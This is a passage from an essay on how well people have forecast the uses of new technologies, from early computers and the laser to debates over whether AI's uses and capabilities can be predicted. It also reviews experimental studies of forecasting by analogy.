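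Watson's real opinion is better documented. IBM's engineers built the Mark I from Aiken's ideas, a project the historian Paul Ceruzzi describes in *Reckoners*. Watson saw little future in making scientific computers and did not believe that scientific work would ever replace business data processing as IBM's main trade. His son later wrote that Watson put punched-card machines and giant computers in "totally separate realms".

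There was some reason to separate business machines from scientific ones. Business equipment handled eight to ten digits with the decimal point fixed for dollars and cents, while Aiken wanted twenty-three digits because scientific quantities can be very large or very small. As late as 1956, he wrote that if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to share its basic logic with one for making out department-store bills, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered". But the British catering company Lyons had been running business work since 1951 on LEO, a computer it developed from Cambridge's scientific machine. This was possible because a general-purpose computer can do both jobs with different programs.

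So Watson's documented mistake was about what computers were for, and only indirectly about how many people would buy. The mistake did not last long at IBM. When the Korean War began, two of the company's staff estimated that they could find thirty customers for a general-purpose scientific machine, which became the 701. Costs forced IBM to double the rent, and to Watson Jr.'s amazement the customers paid. In November 1952, the television network CBS used a rival computer, the UNIVAC, to forecast the presidential election. It predicted 438 electoral votes for Eisenhower, who won 442. The network did not believe the first result and had the operators run the forecast again. According to Revolutions in Communication's *Computers*, the programmers later confessed that they had changed the parameters out of nervousness.

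In *Predicting the market evolution of computers* (2004), Schnaars and Carvalho reviewed published forecasts from the mid-1940s to 1964. They concluded that experts' well-known failure to foresee the computer's importance was confined to the years before 1950, a period of about five years. The IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* summarises their three phases: pessimism in the 1940s, wild optimism in the 1950s and realism from 1958. The optimists escaped embarrassment only because sales soared too. This survey is better evidence than a list of quotations because it covers a whole period and looks for forecasts that were too high as well as too low. However, Schnaars and Carvalho mainly studied expectations of the market, and someone can predict large sales without knowing how buyers will use the computers.

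### Rosenberg on why uses stay hidden

The economist Nathan Rosenberg made the strongest case that people cannot foresee such uses. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), he disputed a view he found in Joseph Schumpeter, that the entrepreneur takes all the big risks and "mere imitators" follow safely once the invention works. Rosenberg held that a working invention raises new questions about what it is good for, and that people answer them badly. He thought "ignorance" was often a better word than "uncertainty", because decision-makers lacked even a slightly informative probability distribution over the possible uses.

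Rosenberg defended Watson's forecast of a small market as reasonable for the computer as it stood just after the war. ENIAC had 18,000 vacuum tubes, and all of them had to work at once. If a tube lasts 10,000 hours on average, a machine with 18,000 of them loses one about every 33 minutes. ENIAC's engineers made the tubes last much longer by running them gently, but still lost one every day or two. Rosenberg thought the mistake was failing to anticipate how much smaller, cheaper, faster and more reliable computers would become, and how that would increase demand. Transistors, which made much of this possible, were not yet used in computers.

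The defence works for predictions about the number of machines. It works less well for Watson and Aiken's strict separation of scientific and business computing, because LEO and the UNIVAC did office work with vacuum tubes, so foreseeing that use did not require predicting better components.

Inventions usually arrive in a primitive state, according to Rosenberg, who cited surveys in which about 80 per cent of research and development spending went on improving existing products. A forecast that assumes the machine will not improve will therefore nearly always be wrong. One of his examples is a committee that the US National Academy of Sciences formed in 1940 to assess gas turbines for aircraft. The committee concluded that a turbine would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, when existing engines weighed slightly over one pound per horsepower. Within a year, Rosenberg reported, the British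 were operating a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. He took these figures second-hand from a 1977 book on telecommunications. They also illustrate a different kind of error, because the committee knew what an aircraft engine was for but misjudged what engineers could build.

The laser is a better example of an unforeseen use. Charles Townes, one of its inventors, recalled that the patent department at Bell Labs at first refused to patent it because light waves had never been important in communications. By the early 1990s, lasers and fibre optics were transforming the telephone system. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, the first fibre-optic one carried 40,000 in 1988, and those that followed could carry nearly 1.5 million. The optical fibres of the early 1960s were not good enough for telephone calls, so to value the laser correctly, the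 lawyers would have had to foresee better fibres as well. They soon changed their minds, however, and Bell Labs applied for the patent in 1958, with the words "maser communications system" in its title.

Rosenberg also found that people tend to see a new technology as a supplement to the old one, because a whole new system is hard to imagine. In the 1830s and 1840s, people saw railways as feeders for canals, to be built where the land was too rough for digging. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to carry private messages to ships and other places that wires could not reach, and did not think of broadcasting. In 1915 the chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company described the wireless telephone as mainly an extension of the wired network. Alexander Graham Bell titled his telephone patent as an improvement in telegraphy, and Western Union turned down the chance to buy it for $100,000.

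That title is weak evidence about what Bell expected. In an 1878 letter to investors, he described telephone wires connecting homes, shops and offices through a central exchange, with lines joining the exchanges of different cities. Rosenberg's account of the transistor has a similar problem. He wrote that *The New York Times* buried the news in a radio column and suggested no use beyond better hearing aids. The column was short and ran on an inside page in July 1948, but it described demonstrations of the transistor in a radio, a telephone system and a television. The people closest to these inventions foresaw more than Rosenberg allowed, though not everything.

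Many inventors were also trying to solve one narrow problem. The steam engine began as a pump for flooded mines and drove factories, railways and ships only after many improvements. Doctors first used beta-blockers for two heart conditions and later for more than twenty disorders. Uses are hardest to foresee when they arise in another industry. Rosenberg's example is air travel, where computers were eventually used to design wings, run reservation systems, train pilots and direct traffic. They were also used with weather satellites to plot routes around high-altitude winds, and he thought this probably saved airlines more than $1 billion a year in fuel. To predict these uses in 1950, an IBM engineer would have needed to know a great deal about aviation and to anticipate weather satellites, which did not yet exist.

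Finally, someone has to connect the technology to a need that people will pay to satisfy. Concorde flew superbly but lost billions. The Walkman used existing batteries, tape and earphones, but Akio Morita of Sony noticed that people might want music while walking. Marconi understood radio's physics, while David Sarnoff, an immigrant with little schooling, saw that it could bring music and news into every household. Even when someone sees the right use for a technology, a newer invention may soon take it over, as fibre optics did with communication satellites in the 1980s.

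Rosenberg concluded that governments should support a variety of research rather than commit early to one large project, and should value markets because they let people with different hunches try them out. He had told economists in 1994 that the future of most major inventions was "obviously not obvious" to contemporaries, according to the Stanford University News Service's *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says*.

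The economic historian Joel Mokyr, replying to Rosenberg, objected to the idea that people had lacked imagination. Writers in the 1950s imagined routine space travel and total control by a central government, among much else, but little of it happened. Mokyr compared technology to biological evolution, in which chance affects both which novelties appear and which survive. A biologist can be sure that a 300-pound insect would die, but that is far from predicting the next species. Mokyr added that people may resist an invention, a source of uncertainty Rosenberg had left out. For example, angry neighbours burned the workshop of Barthélemy Thimonnier, who had invented a sewing machine.

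Luc Soete, the other respondent, doubted that all technologies are equally unpredictable. Drug research relies largely on trial and error, while chip designers follow a fairly straightforward path towards smaller components. If he is right, a forecaster could have known a good deal about how computers would improve without knowing how people would use them.

### People who foresaw more

A few people expected much more of computers than Watson and Aiken did. Rheingold's *Tools for Thought* describes them as a minority who wondered how computers might help people think, while most scientists and engineers were in awe of "giant adding machines".

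Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research during the war, published *As We May Think* in 1945. He worried that scientists were producing more papers than anyone could find or read. His proposed solution, the memex, was a desk that would store its owner's books, letters and notes on microfilm and display them on screens. The owner could link any two pages so that one would call up the other, build long trails of links, and copy a trail for a friend. Bush expected encyclopedias to come with trails already in them. The links resemble those of the World Wide Web, but each memex stood alone. Bush did not base the memex on the electronic calculators he discussed in the same essay, which he expected to run at least a hundred times faster than existing ones. Babbage's idea had been sound, he wrote, but it failed because the parts cost too much, and cheap, reliable, complicated devices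 had since become ordinary.

Edmund Berkeley had worked for Prudential, an insurance company that was among the first businesses to order a UNIVAC. His book *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* came out in 1949, when Hartree still expected only a handful of computers. Elliott quotes its predictions at length in a work also called *Giant Brains*. In Berkeley's library of the future, a reader who wanted to make biscuits would dial the topic into a machine, see a list of books on a screen and, once the machines had developed further, get a copy of the recipe. Machines would schedule factories' orders, workers and materials. People would have small machines at home to keep addresses, work out income tax and manage household accounts. Some day they might carry a "small pocket instrument" that they could talk to and that would store or supply information. Berkeley also expected machines to translate,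 take dictation and recognise things.

These forecasts were remarkably good at anticipating what people would want done, but mostly wrong about the mechanisms. The imagined library searched reels of film, and the home machines had radio tubes. For sending announcements to friends, Berkeley imagined a machine that would read addresses from magnetic tape and print them on envelopes. He did not consider doing without the envelopes.

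The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider tracked his own working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, on tasks such as finding information and plotting graphs. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) he proposed that people and computers work together interactively, and imagined a network of computer centres, ten or fifteen years away, that would also do the work of libraries. The first link of the ARPANET, an ancestor of the internet, was running by 1969. Licklider expected the partnership to last only until machines could think well alone, which he said might take 10 years or 500. In 1968 he and Robert Taylor predicted that within a few years people would communicate better through a machine than face to face. Computers did become a means of communication, but few people would say that communicating through them is better than meeting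 in person.

Gordon Moore, then at the chip maker Fairchild, argued from manufacturing costs. In 1965 he noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year, and he predicted that it would keep doubling, from about 60 to 65,000 by 1975. By his later count, it doubled nine times in that decade instead of ten. He expected cheap chips to lead to home computers, "or at least terminals connected to a central computer", automatic controls for cars, and portable communications equipment. All of them arrived, but Moore hardly discussed what anyone would do with a computer at home.

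In 1972 Alan Kay, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, described the Dynabook, a notebook-sized computer with a flat screen that would weigh under four pounds, with a target price of $500. Apple's first iPad, in 2010, weighed 1.5 pounds and cost $499, less than a fifth of Kay's price after inflation. Kay wanted children to learn by writing their own programs, but most tablet owners never write one. He also reasoned by analogy that easy copying of files would probably not hurt publishers, because photocopiers had not hurt books and tape had not hurt records. He was wrong about recorded music, whose yearly revenue in the United States fell by about half in the fifteen years after 1999, when file-sharing took off.

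| Forecaster | Largely right about | Wrong about or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Bush, 1945 | Linked documents on a personal machine | Digital storage, networks |
| Berkeley, 1949 | Searching libraries, home accounts, a talking pocket device | The mechanisms, electronic mail |
| Licklider, 1960 and 1968 | Interactive computing, networks, communication | How well it would compare with meeting in person |
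| Moore, 1965 | Falling costs, home computers, portable communications | What people would do at home |
| Kay, 1972 | The portable computer's size, weight and price | Children as programmers, the effects of copying |

Bush, Berkeley and Licklider started from chores that people already found tiresome and asked what sort of machine could do them, so they could be right about a use and wrong about the equipment. Moore had several years of data on a steady trend, which nobody could have had in 1945, when there was only one ENIAC. Kay combined the two methods, and his description of a future product is the most exact of the five. None of them had much success predicting uses that didn't address an existing complaint.

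They also had unusual power to make their forecasts come true. Licklider controlled a US defence research budget from 1962 and spent it on interactive computing. Moore co-founded Intel in 1968. Kay's colleagues built the Alto, a desktop machine that he used as a temporary Dynabook. Bush had no such project, but Douglas Engelbart read his essay in 1945 and demonstrated linked documents on a screen in 1968. Their record therefore partly reflects plans that people carried out, and an outsider with the same information might have forecast less accurately.

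### Choosing the mistakes and the visions afterwards

Rosenberg called his evidence "anecdotal" and said he had deliberately chosen important innovations. Soete replied that historians may be drawn to certain technologies because their effects were surprising, and asked for a fuller list of major technologies with a stated basis for including them. Because of this hindsight selection, Rosenberg's cases show that well-informed people sometimes miss the main use of a working invention, for reasons that could easily recur, but not how often this happens.

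Evidence that some people foresaw modern computing has the same problem. Someone who searches thousands of old predictions for anything like a smartphone will find a few, and will find more by reading them generously. Elliott files Berkeley's envelope-addressing machine under "Email", although it is closer to a mailing-label printer. Some of the evidence is fake, such as a picture that Snopes lists as a hoax. It shows a "home computer" with a steering wheel, which a 1954 magazine supposedly predicted for 2004.

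Citing only famous forecasters can also make an idea seem rarer than it was. In 1965, the year of Moore's article, Thomas (1965) wrote in *Computers* that he expected all businesses and most individuals to use computers one day. In *Taking apart the roads ahead*, a historian asks who in the 1960s predicted that the computer might become a personal vehicle of entertainment or communication, and recalls the common belief that there would be a small number of central machines. Licklider and Taylor did predict its use for communication.

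The belief in central machines also led to confident forecasts. In 1966 Manley Irwin, of the US Federal Communications Commission, wrote that within a decade data centres would sell computing power to the public, much as utilities sell electricity. History of Computer Communications reports a General Electric projection that 75 per cent of computers would by 1970 support time-sharing, in which many users share one machine. Cheap personal computers then moved the market away from central machines, and companies did not begin renting out computing on a large scale again until the 2000s.

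Whether a forecast looks right can also depend on when someone checks it. Fourmilab recounts that in the early 1980s almost everyone in the computer industry expected people to shop, bank and communicate on home computers, but after an initial burst home sales fell short. In October 1991, two months after Tim Berners-Lee announced the World Wide Web to the public, the forecaster Paul Saffo wrote in an article collected by Elon University that personal-computer users had dreamed of "electronic cottages" and settled for word processors and spreadsheets.

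## Arguments that the uses of an invention cannot be predicted

Rosenberg's cases show well-informed people missing the main uses of inventions they had in front of them, but leave open whether a more imaginative forecaster could have done better. Several philosophers and scientists argue that, for at least some kinds of forecast, nobody could succeed, however clever or well informed, because of what new knowledge is or what a use is. If they are right, the failures of the 1940s need no psychological explanation, and some forecasts about AI will fail for the same reason.

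### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave the best-known argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By "historicism" he meant theories that claim to discover laws of history and to predict from them what must come next. Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism was his main example. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the five steps:

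1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore the basic aim of historicism is mistaken.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second step. Popper's informal reason for that step was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1843 had worked out how a transistor amplifies a current, the transistor would have been part of the knowledge of 1843 rather than a future discovery.

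Popper admitted that this was not a proof, but said that he had one. According to the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he published it only in 1982, in *The Open Universe*. The proof concerns any "scientific predictor", human or machine, that tries to predict its own future results. Roughly, the predictor cannot state a result until it has done the work that leads to it, and if it finishes that work today, the result is no longer a future one. An outside observer might escape this difficulty by working faster, so Popper applied the argument to whole societies, which have no outside observer to consult.

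McDonough illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply and could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control. When Marx published his theory, he gave capitalists new knowledge about the weaknesses of their system, which they could use to prevent the revolution he predicted. Licklider and Moore, by contrast, helped make their own forecasts come true.

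One objection is that Popper's second step is true only by definition. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* compares him to a professor who tells students that they will not know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The objection succeeds logically but makes little practical difference because, as the article concedes, past discoveries give us ample reason to expect more. It does reduce Popper's "strictly logical" impossibility to a generalisation from experience, which may have exceptions.

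A more damaging objection is that people can predict what future knowledge will achieve without having that knowledge. The same article mentions people who foresaw television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. Moore's forecast is a stronger example because it was numerical. In 1965 he could not have described the manufacturing methods of 1975, but he predicted fairly well how many components those methods would fit on a chip.

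Popper ruled out predictions of history only "to the extent to which" the growth of knowledge may affect it. He accepted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, as in economics, so forecasters can still try to predict a good deal. His argument does not establish how much of the future is unpredictable, since that depends on how strongly discoveries affect whatever is being forecast.

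### Predicting the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example he credited to Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within the next ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, spokes, hub and axle, and then realises that anyone who can describe the wheel this way has already invented it, so nobody is going to invent it in the future.

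MacIntyre meant this to apply to radically new concepts. He thought that much of social life was predictable, for instance from statistics, even where nobody can explain the regularity. His earlier article *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) was more sweeping, and concluded that scientific explanation in the social sciences must fail because their subject matter is not predictable enough. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of this but attributed the unpredictability instead to the way people's interpretations of themselves help make events what they are. Taylor's point applies to computers too, since whether an exchange of short messages is a chore, a game or a courtship depends on what the two people think they are doing, which cannot be worked out from a description of the equipment.

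A good description of a wheel is nearly a set of instructions for making one, but this is not true of most inventions. Berkeley clearly described a use for a "small pocket instrument" that people could talk to, without explaining how to make it. Lovelace described machine composition more than a century before a computer composed anything. Even the Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy stones.

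MacIntyre's argument therefore applies best to inventions whose only difficulty is having the idea. The hashtag is an example. In 2007 Chris Messina suggested on Twitter that people put a # in front of a group's name, and after that there was nothing left to invent. Anyone who had predicted the hashtag in detail in 2006 would have invented it. The same is true of many small conventions that shape how people use a technology, but not of satellites or fibre optics.

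### Kauffman on why nobody can list the uses of a thing

Popper and MacIntyre were concerned with new ideas, but the biologist Stuart Kauffman argues directly about uses. His argument began with evolution. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012) starts with how physicists make predictions. A physicist first fixes a "phase space", the set of all the states a system could be in. For a planet, these are its possible positions and momenta. The laws of motion then determine its path through that space. Longo and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for evolution, because the variables that matter keep changing and nobody can state the new ones in advance.

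The main example Longo and colleagues give is the swim bladder, which lets a fish hold its depth in the water. It developed from the lungs of lungfish. Water got into some lungs, leaving a sac of air and water that could take on a new function. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium might evolve to live only inside them. The bladder would make this way of life possible without causing it, a relation they call "enablement". Similarly, in computing, email enabled junk mail, which created a use for software that filters it. Nobody could have listed such a filter among the computer's uses without first thinking of email.

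*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) calls the possible uses of a part "indefinite and unorderable". "Indefinite" means that we could never know a list of them to be complete, even if it were finite, and "unorderable" means that no rule leads from one use to the next. A car's engine block, for example, can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts. Knowing that the block is heavy enough to hold down paper doesn't tell you whether it has a corner sharp enough to crack a coconut.

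Kauffman's argument is open to a simple objection if it is read as a claim about listing uses. A computer could in principle print every possible sequence of letters up to a thousand words long. The printout would include every use that can be described in that length, even uses that depend on inventions nobody has made. It would be worthless, because almost all of it would be gibberish and nobody could pick out the real uses. The difficulty is therefore in recognising the uses, and Kauffman's argument is more convincing when read as a claim about that.

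Forecasters also seldom need a complete list of an invention's uses. A screwdriver can open a tin of paint or wedge a door, but a manufacturer can safely predict that most buyers will drive screws with it. The endless list of possible uses matters only if one of them might become more important than those we already know. That has happened with the computer but not with the screwdriver, though Kauffman's argument applies equally to both.

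Longo and colleagues mention that octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved strikingly similar eyes, and conclude that evolution is not simply random. Where there is light and a benefit in seeing, eyes are reasonably likely to evolve. Inventors have an advantage over evolution because they can start from a need people have already complained about.

### The argument applied to AI

Roli and colleagues use the engine block to argue that AI of the present kind cannot reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human abilities. They reason that a general intelligence must find new affordances, as a person does when stopping a ceiling leak with a cork, a waxed rag and some tape. In their view, nobody can list an object's affordances in advance or deduce one from another. An algorithm can only combine categories that its designers supplied, explicitly or implicitly,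 so they conclude that it can never find a truly new use. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block as a tool. The robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, but it could not tell that these properties matter and the block's position does not.

On their account, living things are not subject to the limit because they maintain themselves and so have needs, which make some features of the world matter to them. Jaeger (2023) has since argued in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* that AI systems are not, and will not become, proper agents.

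The coconut example is weak support for the limit, because Roli and colleagues accept that a program could find the solution if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things and that coconuts are breakable. A language model can learn these ordinary facts from its training text without anyone entering them one by one. To the objection that machine learning discovers new categories, they answer that the designers still choose the data and the measure of success, so the categories are there "implicitly". But if everything a system can learn counts as something its designers put in, the limit rules out as little as Lovelace's did.

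Roli and colleagues also treat mathematical insight as beyond algorithms, and cite Andrew Wiles's description of his work on Fermat's Last Theorem as stumbling around in dark rooms until he found the light switch. Yet the program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture algorithmically, and newer systems have gone much further. Roli and colleagues would answer that such results, however surprising, follow deductively from what the machine started with, but every proof, including Wiles's, follows deductively from its axioms.

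A commenter on the forum thread *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* disputes another premise, that an AI system's actions do not come from its own internal history, by arguing that the weights a language model acquires in training are such a history. This answers the premise about history but does not address the one about self-maintenance, since no language model repairs or feeds itself. However, Roli and colleagues do not establish that a system must keep itself alive to notice that a corner is sharp.

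Even if they are right that an AI cannot discover affordances, this matters less for forecasting than it might seem, because an AI could still have many uses that nobody had thought of. People find new uses for screwdrivers, which cannot find any themselves.

### What a forecaster could have known in 1843

To see how far these arguments apply, imagine a reader of Lovelace's *Notes* in 1843 who accepts that someone will eventually build a general-purpose machine. This reader might try to predict what the machine will be able to compute, how much computing people will want, or what in particular they will use it for.

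None of these arguments rules out predicting what the machine can compute. A program for the Engine is a deck of cards, and decks, unlike uses, are easy to list in order of length. A deck of twenty-five operation cards, the length of Lovelace's Bernoulli program, has 4²⁵ possible sequences, or about a million billion. Turing's results of the 1930s, including his proof that no general method can determine whether any given program will ever stop, were future knowledge in Popper's sense. But they required no new instrument or experiment, so a Victorian could in principle have worked them out. A Victorian could not have known, however, whether an activity such as recognising a face follows rules that a machine could apply.

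Demand is harder to predict. The reader in 1843 could have predicted that people would want more calculations if calculations became cheaper, which is the kind of conditional forecast Popper allowed, but not how many more. Suppose the quantity people buy is proportional to the price raised to the power −*e*, where *e* measures how strongly buyers respond to price, and the price falls by a factor of a billion. If *e* is 0.5, people buy about 32,000 times as many calculations, and their total spending falls to a 32,000th of what it was. If *e* is 1.5, they buy about 32 trillion times as many and spend 32,000 times as much. The reader had no data from which to estimate *e*, and could not have known that the price would fall so far, because that depended on electronics. Popper's argument is therefore strong against a numerical forecast of demand in 1843, but much weaker once there is a trend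 to extend, as there was for Moore.

The arguments are strongest against predictions of particular uses, but they don't rule out every such prediction. A Victorian could have described the live map as a picture of the surrounding streets that always shows where you are standing. MacIntyre's argument is consistent with this, because the description doesn't explain how to make the map. But the Victorian would have had no good reason to expect such a map. Physicists did not yet know of radio waves, so any probability given would have been a guess. A filter for junk email would have been even harder to predict, because it solves a problem that another use of computers created. The arguments rule out a complete list of uses, and well-founded confidence about uses that depend on discoveries nobody has made. Someone could still guess a single use correctly, or make sound forecasts of uses that meet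 an existing need with known means.

Forecasters of AI today can estimate demand from figures for prices and use. The capabilities of future AI systems are less certain than what the Engine could compute, because they depend on how training turns out and no theorem establishes them. Any list of AI's particular uses is as incomplete as the list of the Engine's uses was in 1843, but more of AI's uses require only existing technology.

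### Predicting the result without the route

Someone who plays chess against a much stronger player cannot predict the opponent's moves, because anyone who could would play equally well. The weaker player can still be almost certain of losing, and this certainty grows with the opponent's ability, even as the moves become harder to predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects advanced systems to be extremely dangerous, calls this "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who had pointed out how hard it is to write characters more intelligent than their author.

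The Elo system predicts average chess scores from the difference between two players' ratings, without any information about openings or tactics. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99.

This reply shows that Popper's third step does not follow from his second, because we may be unable to predict discoveries and still be able to predict a result that many different discoveries would produce. The probability of a result is the sum, over all possible routes, of the probability of each route times the probability of the result given that route. If the result has at least a 90 per cent chance on every route, its overall chance is at least 90 per cent, whichever route is most likely. Kauffman's argument implies that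 any list of routes will be incomplete. If the forecaster allows a 30 per cent chance that events take a route nobody has thought of, and assumes nothing about what happens then, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 per cent, which is still informative.

Babbage's forecast that machines would take over routine arithmetic could have come true through gears, relays, vacuum tubes or transistors. The live map depended on a much narrower set of developments.

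Lohse (2024), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which two types of residents live on a grid and move if too many of their neighbours, say over 70 per cent, are of the other type. Residents scattered at random consistently end up in separate neighbourhoods, despite their tolerance. This separation is predictable, but the only way to find the exact pattern is to run the simulation. Lohse also rejects three arguments that social events are unpredictable in principle, based on the hidden workings of organisations, chaos, and the lack of laws connecting individuals with groups. He points out that social scientists want rough forecasts with probabilities attached, and that nobody expects them to foresee what an organisation will do on a given day. However, Schelling's model works because the modeller has limited the residents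 to staying or moving, whereas inventions add options that were not in the model.

The chess example depends on conditions that often fail outside chess. In chess, we know what the stronger player wants, we have evidence of the difference in skill, and the rules prevent anything else from deciding the game. Without knowing the goal, we can't infer much about the outcome from superior ability. Computing had no single player with a single aim, and its users wanted many different things. Chip makers did share the aim of making components smaller and cheaper, and the forecasts about components were the good ones. We would need separate evidence that an AI system has a stable goal and is more capable than whoever opposes it before we could use the chess reasoning to forecast that it will get its way.

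### Why unforeseeable uses favour neither side

People with opposite expectations accept that much of the future is unforeseeable. The essay *Invention* ends with excitement about this, while Yudkowsky is alarmed that we could not foresee how a superior intelligence would act. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread gradually, also say there is a limit to how far ahead anyone can usefully look. Since they all accept that much is unforeseeable but expect different things, their expectations cannot all follow from that premise.

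Unforeseen uses can be good or bad. Ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay, is as much an unforeseen use of the computer as the live map. Unforeseen uses can also arrive quickly or slowly. Nobody predicted X-rays, and doctors were using them within weeks of Wilhelm Röntgen's announcement, whereas the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable came thirty years after Bell Labs applied for its laser patent.

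A forecaster who takes unknown uses seriously should therefore widen the range of outcomes in both directions. Shifting the middle of the range requires another premise. Someone arguing for caution may add that certain harms would be irreversible, and someone arguing for speed may add that delay would lead to deaths that new medicines could prevent. Either premise may be true, but it needs evidence about the harms or the medicines.

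## How well forecasts, and forecasts by analogy, have done

Even if the arguments against prediction are right, many forecasts could still succeed, and the only way to find out how often they do is to count. Anecdotes don't help, because people choose them in hindsight. A few researchers have collected better evidence, either by asking experts to forecast events whose outcomes the experts did not know, or by scoring every prediction they could check in old books and reports.

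### An experiment with experts and analogies

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested whether analogies help experts predict how conflicts end. They suspected that people who use analogies usually stop looking once they find one that supports their forecast. Their 2004 working paper gives the example of an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, which the US Environmental Protection Agency approved after comparing the site only with Milford Haven in Wales. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

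Green and Armstrong's remedy was to have experts write down their analogies. An administrator describes the situation in a page or two and lists its possible outcomes. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible, notes how each resembles the present situation and differs from it, and rates the similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also matches each case's outcome to one on the list. The administrator then applies a fixed rule, which in the experiment was to forecast the outcome of the case rated most similar.

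One expert, for instance, was forecasting the outcome of a hostile bid for a telephone company and listed three analogies: a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank's buyer had succeeded at roughly its first offer price, so the rule predicted the same outcome for the telephone company.

The researchers used eight real conflicts, disguising those that experts might have recognised, and excluded eight responses from people who recognised a conflict anyway. They recruited experts by email, mostly through lists for specialists in conflict or forecasting. Some experts used the procedure and others made forecasts without it.

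| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telephone company | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Athletes demanding 55% of revenue | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Employee disputing a downgraded job | 25% | 31% | 36% |
| Manufacturer deciding on new plants | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| Supermarket offered a new way to sell appliances | 33% | 38% | 50% |
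| Two countries disputing a river | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 73% | 57% |
| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% |

Unaided experts barely beat guessing. Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but most of the gain came from the two involving athletes and a river. In the other six, average accuracy rose only from 31 to 36 per cent.

Experts who listed two or more analogies were right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for those who listed one. The figure rose to 60 per cent for experts who also had direct experience of their closest analogy, but that result rests on 23 forecasts, or about three per conflict. Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to methods at random, so people who can recall several similar conflicts may be better forecasters anyway. General experience does not explain the difference, because experts with five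 or more years as conflict specialists did slightly worse than the rest.

The experts also gained nothing by overruling their own analogies. They did so in 22 cases and were right in a quarter of them, while the mechanical rule would have been right in 45 per cent. Discussing the problem with colleagues took longer and did not improve accuracy.

A later test on events such as conflicts and epidemics found a smaller benefit. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) reported in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* that structured analogies improved accuracy by 8.4 per cent on average over unaided judgment. Green and Armstrong had found a gain of 14 percentage points, or 44 per cent of the unaided score.

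Even the larger gain would be weak evidence about forecasting the effects of a new technology, which is a harder task. In the experiment, the researchers listed three to six outcomes, one of which always counted as correct. As Kauffman argued, there is no complete list of a new technology's uses. Pay disputes and takeovers are also common enough that an expert may have lived through several, whereas general-purpose technologies are rare and take decades to spread, so hardly anyone has direct experience of more than two or three.

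### Analogies for new products

Companies that are about to launch a product face a problem closer to technology forecasting, since they have no sales figures to extend. Many of them use a model that Frank Bass published in 1969. It divides buyers into innovators, who decide for themselves, and imitators, who are more likely to buy as more people own the product. If *m* is the number of people who will eventually buy and *Y* the number who have bought so far, the rate of new purchases is

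*p*(*m* − *Y*) + *q*(*Y*/*m*)(*m* − *Y*)

where *p* measures innovation and *q* imitation. Suppose that *m* is 10 million, *p* is 0.03 and *q* is 0.38. In the first year 300,000 people buy. In the second year the first term gives 291,000 buyers and the second, now that there are owners to imitate, gives about 111,000 more. Purchases peak about six years after launch. If *p* is 0.003 instead, the peak comes after more than twelve years, so a forecaster who borrows the wrong value can easily miss the date by several years.

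Forecasters borrow *p* and *q* from earlier products that seem similar. In the 1990s Bass and his colleagues asked managers whether satellite television subscriptions would grow more like colour television sales in the 1960s or cable subscriptions in the 1980s. The managers chose cable, and the results looked promising, but the researchers had only five later observations to check them against.

Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*, ran a much larger test. They used 23 products launched in the United States before 1995, including televisions, fax machines and video recorders, to forecast the sales of 21 products launched later, including digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones. They compared the forecasts with 210 yearly sales figures. For each product, they divided the average error by average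 yearly sales. If a product sold a million units a year and the forecasts were typically off by 400,000, the error would be 40 per cent.

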